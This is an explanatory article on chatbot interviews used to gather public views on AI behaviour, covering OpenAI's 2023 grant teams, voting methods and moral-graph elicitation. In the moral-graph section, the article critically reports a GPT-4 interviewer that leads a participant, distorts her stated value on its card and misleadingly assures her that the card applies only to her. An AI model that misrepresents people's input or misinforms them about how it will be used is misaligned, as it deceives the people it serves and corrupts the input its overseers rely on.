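# Chatbot interviews used to gather public input on how AI systems should behave

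## What is a chatbot interview about AI behavior, and what is it for?

A chatbot interview is a conversation in which a language model asks a person questions and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. Since 2023, AI developers and academic researchers have used these interviews to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice or criticize a politician. Some of these developers and researchers then turn the answers into values or rules that a developer can use to train a model. The format combines the long, open-ended interviews that sociologists conduct with a few dozen people and the short questionnaires that pollsters give to thousands.

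### Where a model's behavior comes from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". By predicting words in billions of sentences, which developers call pre-training, a model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but also picks up the biases of the text. Pre-training doesn't give the model a consistent way of responding, because the internet contains many kinds of replies to similar questions, and learning to predict text doesn't teach the model which one a helpful assistant should give.

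The next stage, fine-tuning, narrows the model's behavior. In broad terms, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this in early 2023 by writing guidelines that human reviewers used to rate possible replies to sample requests. The model then generalized from the ratings to requests nobody had foreseen. Some guidelines were specific, such as a ban on completing requests for illegal content, while others were looser, such as advice to avoid taking a position on controversial topics.

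Models now do part of this work themselves. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behavior. The January 2026 version adds long explanations to what used to be a bare list. Claude uses the document to generate example conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI presented the latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026. It groups the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Neither company claims that its models always follow its document, but changing a sentence in either one can change the replies that a great many people get.

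Someone has to choose those sentences, because users want incompatible things. One person with chest pain at midnight wants a straight answer from a chatbot, while another thinks no machine should attempt one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very clever model could not work out the right response to contested requests unaided, because in matters of ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." It grants that intelligence may be enough in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

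Letting each user customize the model would remove some of the conflict, and it works well for tone and length. But many users never change a setting, so the developer must still choose defaults. It must also decide which limits no user can lift. The Model Spec contains both defaults and fixed limits. A default for medical questions and a hard rule about weapons each apply to people who would have chosen differently.

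### Why developers began asking the public in 2023

After ChatGPT's launch, users shared replies that they found politically biased or offensive. In February 2023, OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid. It also wrote that setting all the limits itself would break its charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power". It said that people who use or are affected by such systems should have some influence over the rules.

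Three months later, OpenAI announced a grant program for teams willing to test democratic ways of setting those rules. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for applications, suggested questions to put to the public, such as when an assistant should offer emotional support and under what conditions, if any, it may give medical, financial or legal advice. The company encouraged teams to pick questions that a plain yes or no could not adequately answer. Ordinary polls are less suited to such questions, which probably helps explain why some teams turned to conversation.

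These are the company's stated reasons, but a company criticized for bias also benefits from being able to point to public involvement. In its call, OpenAI listed "participation washing", or collecting public input for show, among the things that can go wrong. It also made clear that the experiments would not bind the company, at least for now.

### How the interview runs

The interviewing model works from an interview prompt, a set of written instructions on what to ask, how to follow up and when to stop. *Conversations at Scale*, a paper by two researchers at the London School of Economics (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), includes a full example. Their prompt gives the model the role of a professor who specializes in qualitative research. An outline then sets the topic, a limit of about 30 questions, and the exact wording of the opening question, so that everyone starts from the same place.

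The rest is mostly interviewing advice familiar to sociology students. The interviewer should ask open questions and never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". It should ask about particular events, since generalizations are easy to make, and find out why the person holds a view and where it came from. If someone cannot answer, it should try another angle before moving on. The sample follow-up questions are plain, such as "Why is this important to you?" and "Can you offer an example?"

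In a chatbot interview, a program sends the model the interview prompt and the conversation so far, and the model returns its next question. The person types an answer, and the program adds the question and answer to the record and sends everything to the model again. When the outline is finished or the person wants to stop, the model replies with a prearranged code instead of a question, and the program shows a closing message and ends the chat. A different code ends the conversation if the person writes something legally or ethically problematic. These instructions don't guarantee that the model will comply. Geiecke and Jaravel report that models have trouble keeping even to one question per message.

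Designers disagree about how much to leave to the model. Geiecke and Jaravel let a single model run the whole conversation, partly because using several models that check one another can keep a respondent waiting for several seconds. Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, worry that answers will be hard to compare if the model words every question afresh, since two people may never have answered the same one. On their platform, the researcher writes the main questions, which the program can deliver word for word, and the model improvises only the follow-ups. Separate checks determine whether an earlier answer already covers a question, whether the person is refusing to reply, and whether the topic has had enough follow-ups.

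*ConvScale* (2026) uses a planning model to make a similar decision. After each answer, the model chooses whether to follow up, go to the next question, or end the interview, based on whether the reply was vague or off topic and whether another question would improve the data. Anthropic (2025) uses a middle approach in its tool, Anthropic Interviewer. The tool drafts a plan from the research goals, human researchers edit it, and the model then adapts within that plan during a 10 to 15 minute interview with each person.

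A tightly scripted interview makes answers easier to count, but a looser one lets people raise worries the designers never had. This is a large part of the reason to interview people about AI behavior, since the designers often work for the company whose model is being discussed.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a pollster asks a school bus driver whether an AI chatbot should give medical advice, and she can answer yes, no or not sure. She picks no, and the pollster records nothing else about her opinion.

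In a chatbot interview she gives the same answer, and the model asks whether she can describe a time when this came up. She types that her father takes pills for his heart. One evening he felt dizzy, described it to a chatbot and read that he was probably dehydrated, so he waited two days before he called the clinic. The model then asks what she would have wanted the chatbot to do. She says she is glad that it explains his pills, because he can't make sense of the leaflets, but she minds that it reassured him. She thinks it should have told him to call someone that night, and told him why.

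So she answered no without objecting to medical advice in general. Another person with exactly the same view might tick yes, and the poll would put the two on opposite sides. A rule-writer can do little with her no, but could use her longer answer to write a specific rule. It would say that an AI system should explain a prescribed medicine but should not play down a new symptom in someone with a heart condition.

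The wording of the follow-up questions matters a great deal. If the model had asked whether a warning label would have solved the problem, she might well have agreed, and the researchers would have counted her answer as evidence of public demand for warning labels. Her story, however useful, also doesn't show how many other people would draw the line where she does.

### Polls, votes, focus groups and human interviews

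Polls are good at counting how many people hold a view. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in a single week of June, drawing them from a standing panel so that the results would describe the whole adult population. Pollsters aim for a representative sample, meaning a group recruited to match a population on chosen traits, such as age, sex and party. The weakness of polls is that people must choose from fixed options. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that answers can shift substantially with the wording of a question and the choices on offer, and that many people take a middle answer whenever a survey has one.

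Polis is an online tool in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's, with no interview. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. The software stores the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and sorts people who vote alike into between two and five opinion groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

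To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates together. If two groups each agree at a rate of 0.9, the score is 0.81. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.09, even if the approving group is far larger. This protects minorities. But the bus driver would have to make her point in fewer than 140 characters, the limit given on the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page, and nobody would ask her to clarify it.

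In a focus group, a moderator leads perhaps half a dozen people through a discussion, and they can change one another's minds or talk over one another. A human interviewer gives one person full attention and can hear hesitation that a text chat doesn't convey. Both methods are difficult to use with large numbers of people. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) identifies the supply of trained interviewers as the constraint, and *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists the time needed for planning, scheduling and analysis in addition to the conversation.

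With a chatbot, a shortage of interviewers no longer limits how many people can be interviewed. *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale*, an article in the magazine Times Higher Education, put the cost of using Geiecke and Jaravel's tool with a recruitment platform at about £3 to £4 per participant. The largest exercise so far, described in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, drew participants from 159 countries and 70 languages after a week of invitations in December 2025. However, some of the labor shifts to analysis. Jaravel told the magazine that researchers can end up with "millions" of sentences to sift.

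| Method | Depth | Cost | Usual scale | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Low; fixed options | Low per answer, once a panel exists | About a thousand people or more | A percentage for each option |
| Polis | Low per vote, but participants write the statements | Low; the software is free | 40 to 40,000 people | A grid of votes and a map of opinion groups |
| Focus group | High; people react to one another | High | Under a dozen people per session | A transcript of a group discussion |
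| Human interview | High; the interviewer can probe at length | High | Dozens of people | A long transcript for each person |
| Chatbot interview | Between a poll and a good human interview | About £3 to £4 per person in one estimate | Hundreds to tens of thousands of people | A short transcript for each person |

In its 2023 call, OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by transparent means. Chatbot interviews alone do not meet this definition, however many are held, because participants talk only to the chatbot and make no decision together. Organizers who want participants to exchange views or reach a decision have to add a further stage, such as a vote on the interview findings.

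### From conversation to rule

The interview is one step in a longer process. In the bus driver's case, somebody first recruits her, perhaps through a survey firm or a pop-up inside the chatbot she already uses, and that choice determines whose views can be included. The model then interviews her. Next, researchers or a model put her answer into a fixed form so that they can compare it with others. The form may be a tag, such as "wants urgent symptoms flagged", or a values card, which is a short record of what a person pays attention to when making a choice based on one value.

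The project team then combines the records by counting them, grouping them or letting participants vote on them. The detail about her father is lost at this step, if it wasn't lost earlier. The volume of records is not the only difficulty. In its account of the grant program, OpenAI listed producing a coherent output that still represents diverse viewpoints among the challenges that teams faced. Someone then writes a rule, and a developer either fine-tunes a model on it or adds it to the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A project can also stop well before that point and publish a report.

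A language model can do four separate jobs in this pipeline. An interviewer questions one person and chooses the follow-ups. A moderator looks after a discussion among people, for example by keeping it on topic or screening out abusive comments, a task that Polis leaves to human moderators. A summarizer condenses what people have already said. A drafter proposes the text of a statement or a rule. Different systems can do these jobs within one study, as when Anthropic had one AI system conduct its interviews and a separate one read the transcripts and cluster the themes.

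The label "AI-assisted" covers all four, and many projects that carry it contain no chatbot interview. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, about 1,000 people ranked four possible replies to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices in writing, but no model asked them questions. Afterward, a model drafted proposed changes to the Model Spec to bring it closer to the rankings. Anthropic's earlier Collective Constitutional AI also gathered public views, in order to shape Claude's behavior, without using chatbot interviews.

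If an interviewer leads a person toward an answer, the person can object during the interview. But if a summarizer wrongly files the bus driver under "opposes medical advice", she will not find out unless the designers show her the summary.

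## What did the ten teams OpenAI funded in 2023 build and find?

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a grant program that paid ten outside teams to test ways of gathering public views on how AI systems should behave. Nearly all the teams used AI, but only two had a chatbot interview people one at a time. Most of the others used models to run group discussions, sort what people wrote, or draft rules.

### The program

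Each team received $100,000. OpenAI wanted a working prototype, tested with at least 500 people, and a public report by October 20, 2023, which left about three months. Teams could choose from eight questions or write their own. All eight were about how a model responds to users, so that OpenAI could change a model to follow the public's answer and compare it with the original. OpenAI told applicants that it cared more about better methods than about the answers.

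OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its review of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams. Their members came from 12 countries and from fields including law, journalism and peace-building.

For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) read the reports and heard from six of the teams. They concluded that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, a tool for voting on statements. They traced this to OpenAI's call for applications, which required methods that work at scale and sketched an imaginary system in which a chatbot coached people as they voted on statements. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that ten teams independently found this approach to be the best.

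### What each team built

The table draws on the short descriptions that OpenAI (2023) published with the teams' code, and on the teams' own accounts.

| Project | What participants did | The language model's job | What came out | Chatbot interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Fine-Tuning (Meaning Alignment Institute) | Talked to a chatbot about their values, then compared values | Interviewer; drafter of values cards | A moral graph | Yes |
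| Inclusive.AI (University of Illinois and partners) | Talked to a chatbot, joined a forum, then voted | Interviewer | Votes on four ways to handle stereotyped images | Yes |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable (Rappler) | Typed in a group chat, or spoke in a focus group led by a person | Moderator, summarizer and drafter | 95 policy ideas | Partly; the chatbot questioned groups |
| Deliberation at Scale (Common Ground, now Dembrane) | Joined small video calls and gave opinions on statements | Moderator | 226 statements that people agreed on | No |
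| Collective Dialogues (Remesh and partners) | Answered open questions, voted on one another's answers, then voted on a draft policy | Summarizer and drafter; also helped to predict votes | Three sets of guidelines | No |
| Recursive Public (vTaiwan, Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute) | Wrote statements and voted on them in Polis | Summarizer | Lists of shared and disputed priorities | No |
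| Aligned (Energize AI) | Judged proposed guidelines | An algorithm modeled on Community Notes did the ranking | Guidelines for AI models | No |
| Case Law for AI Policy (University of Washington) | Ranked possible replies to sample requests and rewrote the requests | Helped to write new sample requests | A collection of cases with judgments | No |
| Generative Social Choice (Harvard) | Wrote their opinions in free text | Drafted statements and predicted who would agree | A slate | No |
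| Ubuntu-AI (University of Michigan) | African artists supplied their work | An image generator trained on that work | A platform for crediting and paying the artists | No |

Case Law for AI Policy moved furthest from written principles. Its team borrowed the idea of precedent from the courts, where a judge decides a new case partly by looking at similar old ones. At an OpenAI demonstration day in September 2023, the team presented a tool that displays a request to an AI assistant and several types of reply. Participants drag each type to show how desirable they find it. They can also change one feature of the request, chosen from a list experts drew up, with a model helping to write the new version. A later system could look up the most similar cases when a new request arrives. The bus driver from the earlier example could rank "explain the pills and tell him to call the clinic" above "reassure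 him" without anyone having to write a general rule, though the tool would not prompt her to explain her ranking.

Aligned borrowed its ranking method from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that displays a correction when people who usually disree rate it helpful. Its team used the method to look for AI guidelines that people on opposing sides support.

### Rappler's chatbot moderator

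The Philippine news site Rappler came close to interviewing people, but its chatbot spoke to them in groups. In its chat room, aiDialogue, Rappler prompted ChatGPT to act as "Rai", a focus group moderator. Rai gathered people's answers, summed up the discussion, asked follow-up questions and then suggested rules for AI systems. The Daily Guardian's *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm* (2023) reported that participants were anonymous, partly to reduce name-calling.

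A single model handled three tasks, so a misunderstanding in the conversation could pass directly into a proposed rule. Rappler kept the groups small and filled each with people of similar backgrounds to make it easier to trace a policy idea back to what participants had said. It also ran focus groups with human moderators, online and in person, for people who preferred talking to typing.

By October 19, 2023, the team had held 15 aiDialogue sessions, four of which combined human and AI moderation. The sessions produced 95 initial policy ideas. Participants saw that the chatbot could reach more people, but more of them found the human-led sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and said those sessions made them feel heard. Rappler also found that the models were poor at writing enforceable rules, and concluded that human experts had to help draft them. Rappler later explained that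 some errors by OpenAI's transcription tool in the spoken sessions changed the meaning of what people had said.

The preference for human moderators is believable but hard to measure from this trial. Rappler let people use the format they were comfortable with, so the groups may have differed from the start. People also typed to Rai but spoke to the human moderators, and some may simply have preferred talking to typing. Rappler reported the number of sessions and ideas, but not how many people took part or what share of them preferred a human. The count of 95 ideas also doesn't show how many were distinct or good.

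DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* describes a later Rappler app that includes the chatbot, Rai. In the app, AI flags comments that may break the rules, and a human moderator decides what to do about them.

### Inclusive.AI and its voting experiment

The Inclusive.AI team wanted to reach people whom technology companies rarely consult, particularly people with disabilities and people in poorer countries. *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, reports on 183 participants, half in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan.

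The process began with a chatbot interview. Participants saw a picture that OpenAI's image generator had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", and the chatbot asked whether they would want it presented differently. It then asked them to clarify anything vague in their answers and helped them put their expectations into words. Participants could then discuss the subject with one another in a forum. The team describes the chatbot as talking to individuals and the group stage as a conversation among people, whereas Moats and Ganguly describe the chatbot as a moderator of group discussions.

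Finally, participants voted on what the developer should do about such images. The four options were to leave the model unchanged, use more information about the user, track and apply each user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests. The team drew these options from what participants had said to the chatbot and to one another.

The experiment tested a voting system taken from decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members decide on proposals by spending tokens. The team randomly assigned participants to one of four arrangements, each pairing one of two voting methods with one of two ways of handing out tokens. One method was a form of ranked voting. The other was quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens spent. Four tokens give a person two votes and 100 tokens give ten, so people can show strong feeling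 about an option, but each additional vote takes more tokens than the last.

In half of the groups, everyone held the same number of tokens. In the rest, a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens, so each of them had 16 times as many as each of the others. Quadratic voting shrinks that advantage, so a richer person who puts all their tokens on one option gets four times as many votes as a poorer person who does the same.

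The voting method affected how people spread their tokens. Among the first 102 participants, those using ranked voting gave about 25% to 28% of their tokens to the option of using more information about the user, while those using quadratic voting gave it about 15% or 16%. A difference this large in the overall pattern would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Unequal token holdings had no detectable effect, but with only about 25 people in each group, the team could easily have missed a modest one. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic arrangement.

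These results are more informative about voting than about interviewing. Because every group went through the chatbot stage, the experiment cannot show whether the conversation improved anyone's judgment. On average, participants rated their enjoyment of the process 6.2 out of 7 and their trust 5.8. But 52% of them already used tools like ChatGPT almost every day, and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical of people left behind by technology. Moats and Ganguly also note that satisfaction differed between people who had trusted AI beforehand and those who had not.

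### Deliberation at Scale's video calls

A large, mostly Dutch group built Deliberation at Scale and later renamed the application Common Ground. People signed in to a web page that matched them with strangers for small video calls, and an AI system moderated the discussion.

The third and last test had 449 participants. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes a LinkedIn post in which team member CeesJan Mol gave the results. Participants expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves, and Mol counted 226 statements on which people agreed. Some participants complained that others had left in the middle of a discussion. One participant couldn't tell whether anybody had seen their answers, because no one replied.

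That averages only about 11 opinions per statement. If nine out of eleven randomly chosen people agree with a statement, support in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 95%. The people in these calls were not randomly chosen, and Mol does not explain in the post how much agreement a statement needed to join the 226. The test showed that strangers could hold a video discussion without a human host and find things to agree on. The list of statements is a starting point for a larger vote.

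The team doubted that one format would suit everyone. Its report, in a passage that Moats and Ganguly reproduce, cites a commentator's remark that "Socio-cultural specificity, not generalisability, might be a strength".

### Collective Dialogues and the outvoted minority

The Collective Dialogues team produced the most detailed figures in the program, but it did not use interviews. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used Remesh, a platform on which a moderator puts questions to hundreds of people at once. Participants read background material, type an answer to an open question, and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. Nobody can read all the answers, so a statistical model predicts how each person would have voted on the rest.

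The team ran the process three times with Americans, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. For each topic, 250 or 300 people first gave their views. The software then scored every answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. If party were the only division, an answer accepted by 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would score 40, while one accepted by 65% and 60% would score 60. The groups were also based on age, gender, religion, race and education, which made a high score harder to get.

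GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, summarized the highest-scoring answers and drafted 30 to 40 policy clauses from them. It also rated, from 0 to 1, how well each clause followed from the answer that best supported it, and the software multiplied that rating by the answer's score. In one example, a clause rated 0.8 was based on an answer that scored 0.6, so the clause received 0.48. The organizers used the ranked list to choose 7 to 15 clauses, and experts revised them. Doctors, for instance, objected that "trusted sources" was undefined, so the team added a ranking that puts medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last. A second group of 250 or 300 people commented on the revised policy, and a third group of 1,000 voted on the final text.

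| Guidelines | People recruited | Cost of recruiting them | Overall support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

All three sets of guidelines had at least 72% support in every party group ("over 72%" in OpenAI's review). This is notable for vaccine information, which the team chose because it divides Americans. Each run took about two weeks.

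The true level of support is probably lower. In the final vote on medical advice, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans in a Pew survey that year. Of these excited participants, 87% supported the policy, compared with 54% of those who were mainly concerned. Weighting the groups to match Pew's figures lowers support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues warn that support could be as much as 10% lower than they measured.

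Some clauses also had more support than others. In the medical guidelines, 81% supported a rule that the AI should always make clear it is not a qualified professional. Only 63% supported the clause telling it to answer general medical questions with research and links, and to give no diagnosis or treatment advice. That clause may have had less support because, unlike a disclaimer, it withholds information that some people want.

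According to OpenAI, every session included a small group who felt strongly that restricting AI assistants from answering certain questions was always wrong. Because the group was small, majority voting led to outcomes they strongly disagreed with.

The scoring method did not protect them, although it was meant to find policies with support across divides. It protects only groups that the organizers have defined in advance, such as women or Republicans. If 8% of the people in every such group object fiercely to a clause, its score can still be 92. Polis, which Konya and colleagues mention as an alternative approach, groups people by how they vote, so it is more likely to detect such a minority. Developers would still have to decide whether to give way to the objectors.

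### Recursive Public

The Recursive Public team used Polis itself, with three sets of participants, and used language models only to group and summarize the statements. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) found wide agreement among an international group of 528 people asked to set priorities for governing AI. Of 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement.

A group of 327 young people then considered a harder question, whether AI should adapt its answers on subjects such as women's rights to the local culture. Only 2 of their 51 statements reached the same level. In Taiwan, where 212 people took part, 43 of 75 statements on this question reached it.

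Devine and colleagues conclude that agreement on broad principles may break down when people have to decide narrower questions. This is likely, but their comparison changes the participants as well as the question. The international group was also unrepresentative of the public, since 52% of its members worked in or around AI and about 65% were men. The team recruited through newsletters, social media and its own contacts, and defends this as a way to bring in affected and expert groups rather than a cross-section of the population.

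### Did public opinion really change from day to day?

A main lesson in OpenAI's review is that many teams found public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The company inferred that developers might need to collect public input often. It gave no figures for these changes and did not say which teams had measured them. It described Democratic Fine-Tuning, Case Law and Inclusive.AI only as examples of different ways to record a view.

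A team could detect a daily change only by asking the same people the same question on different days, or by drawing large, closely matched samples. Collective Dialogues held three rounds on each topic, but it recruited participants separately for each round and gave each round a different task. Its before-and-after questions measured change within a single session. The Inclusive.AI experiment compared people under different voting rules. Devine and colleagues wanted to follow a debate over time, but wrote that they would need a longer project.

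Chance alone could make opinion appear to shift a good deal. If a team asked 250 people a question on Monday and a different 250 on Tuesday, the results could differ by eight percentage points even if exactly half the public would say yes on both days. The gap could be wider if Tuesday's group included more people who are excited about AI, because that attitude strongly affected support in Collective Dialogues.

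Wording can affect the results even more. OpenAI reports that an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the guidelines should be updated regularly, but that figure combines three versions of the clause. The medical version, which called the policy "a dynamic framework", got 74%. The version for wars and conflicts, which said changes would be "transparently and promptly communicated", got 92%, and the vaccine version got 88%. Because participants read different sentences about different subjects, the 18-point gap between the medical and war versions doesn't show that opinion changed between runs.

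Among Recursive Public's young participants who voted either way, about 28% agreed that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, while about 58% agreed that in very religious countries AI tools should reflect those traditions. Under both statements, AI would adapt to local norms, but a summary that treated them as the same question would make the group look inconsistent.

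Opinions may still have really changed, since many participants had probably never thought about how a chatbot should discuss vaccines, and people easily change their minds about unfamiliar topics. The published evidence doesn't separate real change from noise. A developer should ask more often if people are changing their minds, but if the samples and wording are at fault, asking more often will only produce more contradictory results, and the money would be better spent on larger samples and fixed questions.

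### Confidence in the public and unease about AI

Taking part seems to have raised people's opinion of the public. Before and after the first two rounds on a topic, Konya and colleagues asked participants whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. OpenAI's review reports the same effect for Deliberation at Scale.

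Reading a few dozen sensible answers from strangers probably encouraged some participants. But they had just spent a paid session giving the organizers their insights, and some may have said yes out of politeness. The team had no comparison group that read about the topic without the discussion, and it did not check whether the effect lasted. A similar doubt applies to the rise in overall support for the policies, which the team last measured after people had voted on the clauses one by one.

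OpenAI found that some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how organizers were using it. The Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public teams held discussions with a city government and other groups, who were interested in the technology but cautious about how much influence democratic institutions should give to AI systems and the companies that make them.

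In the Collective Dialogues team's process, GPT-4 drafted policy clauses, people chose among them, experts revised them and the public voted at the end. Across all the sessions, 75% of participants said they would trust the process to produce a policy that reflects informed public consensus. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that combining AI with human decisions can be efficient and still seem legitimate. However, the team did not test a version with more AI or with none, so the human steps may not be the reason participants trusted the process.

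The trust figures also leave out people who never signed up. OpenAI acknowledged that participants recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and Moats and Ganguly suspect that a chatbot moderator puts off people who distrust the technology. They suggest that such people may need a human moderator, which Rappler had offered.

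## How does the moral-graph method turn a conversation into ranked values?

Democratic Fine-Tuning, the other project in OpenAI's program that interviewed people one at a time, used its chatbot interviews to collect and rank values, whereas Inclusive.AI used them to prepare people for a vote. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot interviews each participant and writes down one value on a values card. Participants then read short stories about people who move from one value to another, and judge whether those people became wiser. When enough participants agree, the program draws an arrow between the two cards, and it ranks the cards by following the arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues offer the resulting network, the moral graph, as an alignment target, a data structure that developers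 can turn into a training objective for a model. They left the training for later work.

### What counts as a value

When people talk about their values, they usually state goals, rules or slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values described specifically enough that a person could tell whether a chatbot's reply followed them. They used the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of a value as a criterion that someone uses in making a choice and that is not just a means to another end.

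An example in the moral-graph paper is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. You need one that is open, and you may also want one where you can talk intimately. Intimacy is a value because it is part of what you cherish in the friendship, whereas opening hours matter only because they make the dinner possible. This distinction draws on Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, that people judge their own motives as noble or base, not just as stronger or weaker. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats strong evaluation as the central concept of Taylor's work.

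The difference is clearest in one of the team's questions, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT what she should do.

| What a participant might offer | Example | What a developer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | Replies that advise against abortion are better than replies that support it | Which reply the person likes, but not why |
| A rule | Follow the word of the religious leader | What to do, but not what the rule is for |
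| A slogan | "Pro-choice" | Which side the person is on |
| A broad value | Tradition | Very little, since people mean different things by it |
| A criterion used in choice | Can the reply help her find people with more life experience to talk to? | Something to look for in a reply |

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust preferences. A person who puts career ahead of relationships produces the same ranking whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. The weakness of written principles is that a model can interpret them in several ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers.

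A single familiar word can cover several values. Klingefjord (2024) used honesty as an example in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about the method. One honest person notices how a statement feels in the body and whether they can fully endorse it. Another watches for words that a listener might take too strongly. A third checks whether the evidence supports the claim. These people look for different things, so the method puts each kind of honesty on a separate card.

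Klingefjord and colleagues call each thing a person looks for an "attentional policy". A card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of these policies. The list matters most, and it should contain only policies that the person sees as part of living well.

The team expects such cards to be hard to manipulate, because people learn what to look for only by making that kind of choice. A campaign can spread a slogan more easily than the habit of noticing when a listener has misunderstood. The team claims this only for sincere participants, and for them it is plausible. But a model writes the list of what to look for, so someone could approve a fluent card about a kind of honesty they have never practiced.

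### One woman's interview

Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: the one about abortion, a parent's question about how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

Klingefjord and colleagues published the full conversation with one woman who chose the abortion question. She began by writing that the girl in the question should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. She was a hard case for the method because, when the team had a model rate how ideological the opening answers were, hers got the highest score of any on this question.

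The chatbot's instructions give it four ways to turn an answer like hers into an attentional policy. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to in similar choices, when they act on the value they seem to be describing. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask about a time when the person lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it can ask what a role model they admire for living by the value would notice.

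The chatbot immediately asked this woman about her history. She answered with a commandment, "Thou shalt not kill", so it asked again, about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She wrote that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot asked what she paid attention to when she reflected like this. She said she thought of how others would feel, remembered how scared she had been, and saw that she had not considered the full outcome of her actions. She also said she looked to the Bible when in doubt.

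Before it writes a card, the chatbot should check that the policies are not merely instrumental. Here it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. This was a weak check, because yes was the natural answer to both questions and feeling confident could itself be an instrumental benefit. The design post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023) had already listed "leading the witness" among the risks of having a chatbot help people put their values into words.

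According to the card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. It lists situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The woman had not mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits her concern for how others would feel, which she had brought up herself.

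She could ask for changes until she was satisfied, and she objected that the card was right only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. This was misleading, because *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's October 2023 report, gives the goal as a single model that works across ideological groups and cultures. She agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the published card does not include that limit.

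One conversation can't show how often this happened, and in the trial most participants said that their cards expressed what they cared about. But it does show the method deliberately removing a claim about what is true. In her opening answer, the woman said that a fetus has a soul and that killing it is murder. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as an ideological statement and look for a personal value underneath it. *OpenAI x DFT* acknowledges that people agree more about what a model should take into account than about how it should respond. Some of the agreement therefore comes from asking an easier question. The report also says that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, in which case the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person.

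### How the program merges cards

Two people may describe the same value in different words, so the program has to match their descriptions before anyone can compare values. It keeps a pool of cards, which starts empty. After each interview, a model drafts a card. Before showing it to the participant, the program turns the card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks in the pool for cards with similar embeddings.

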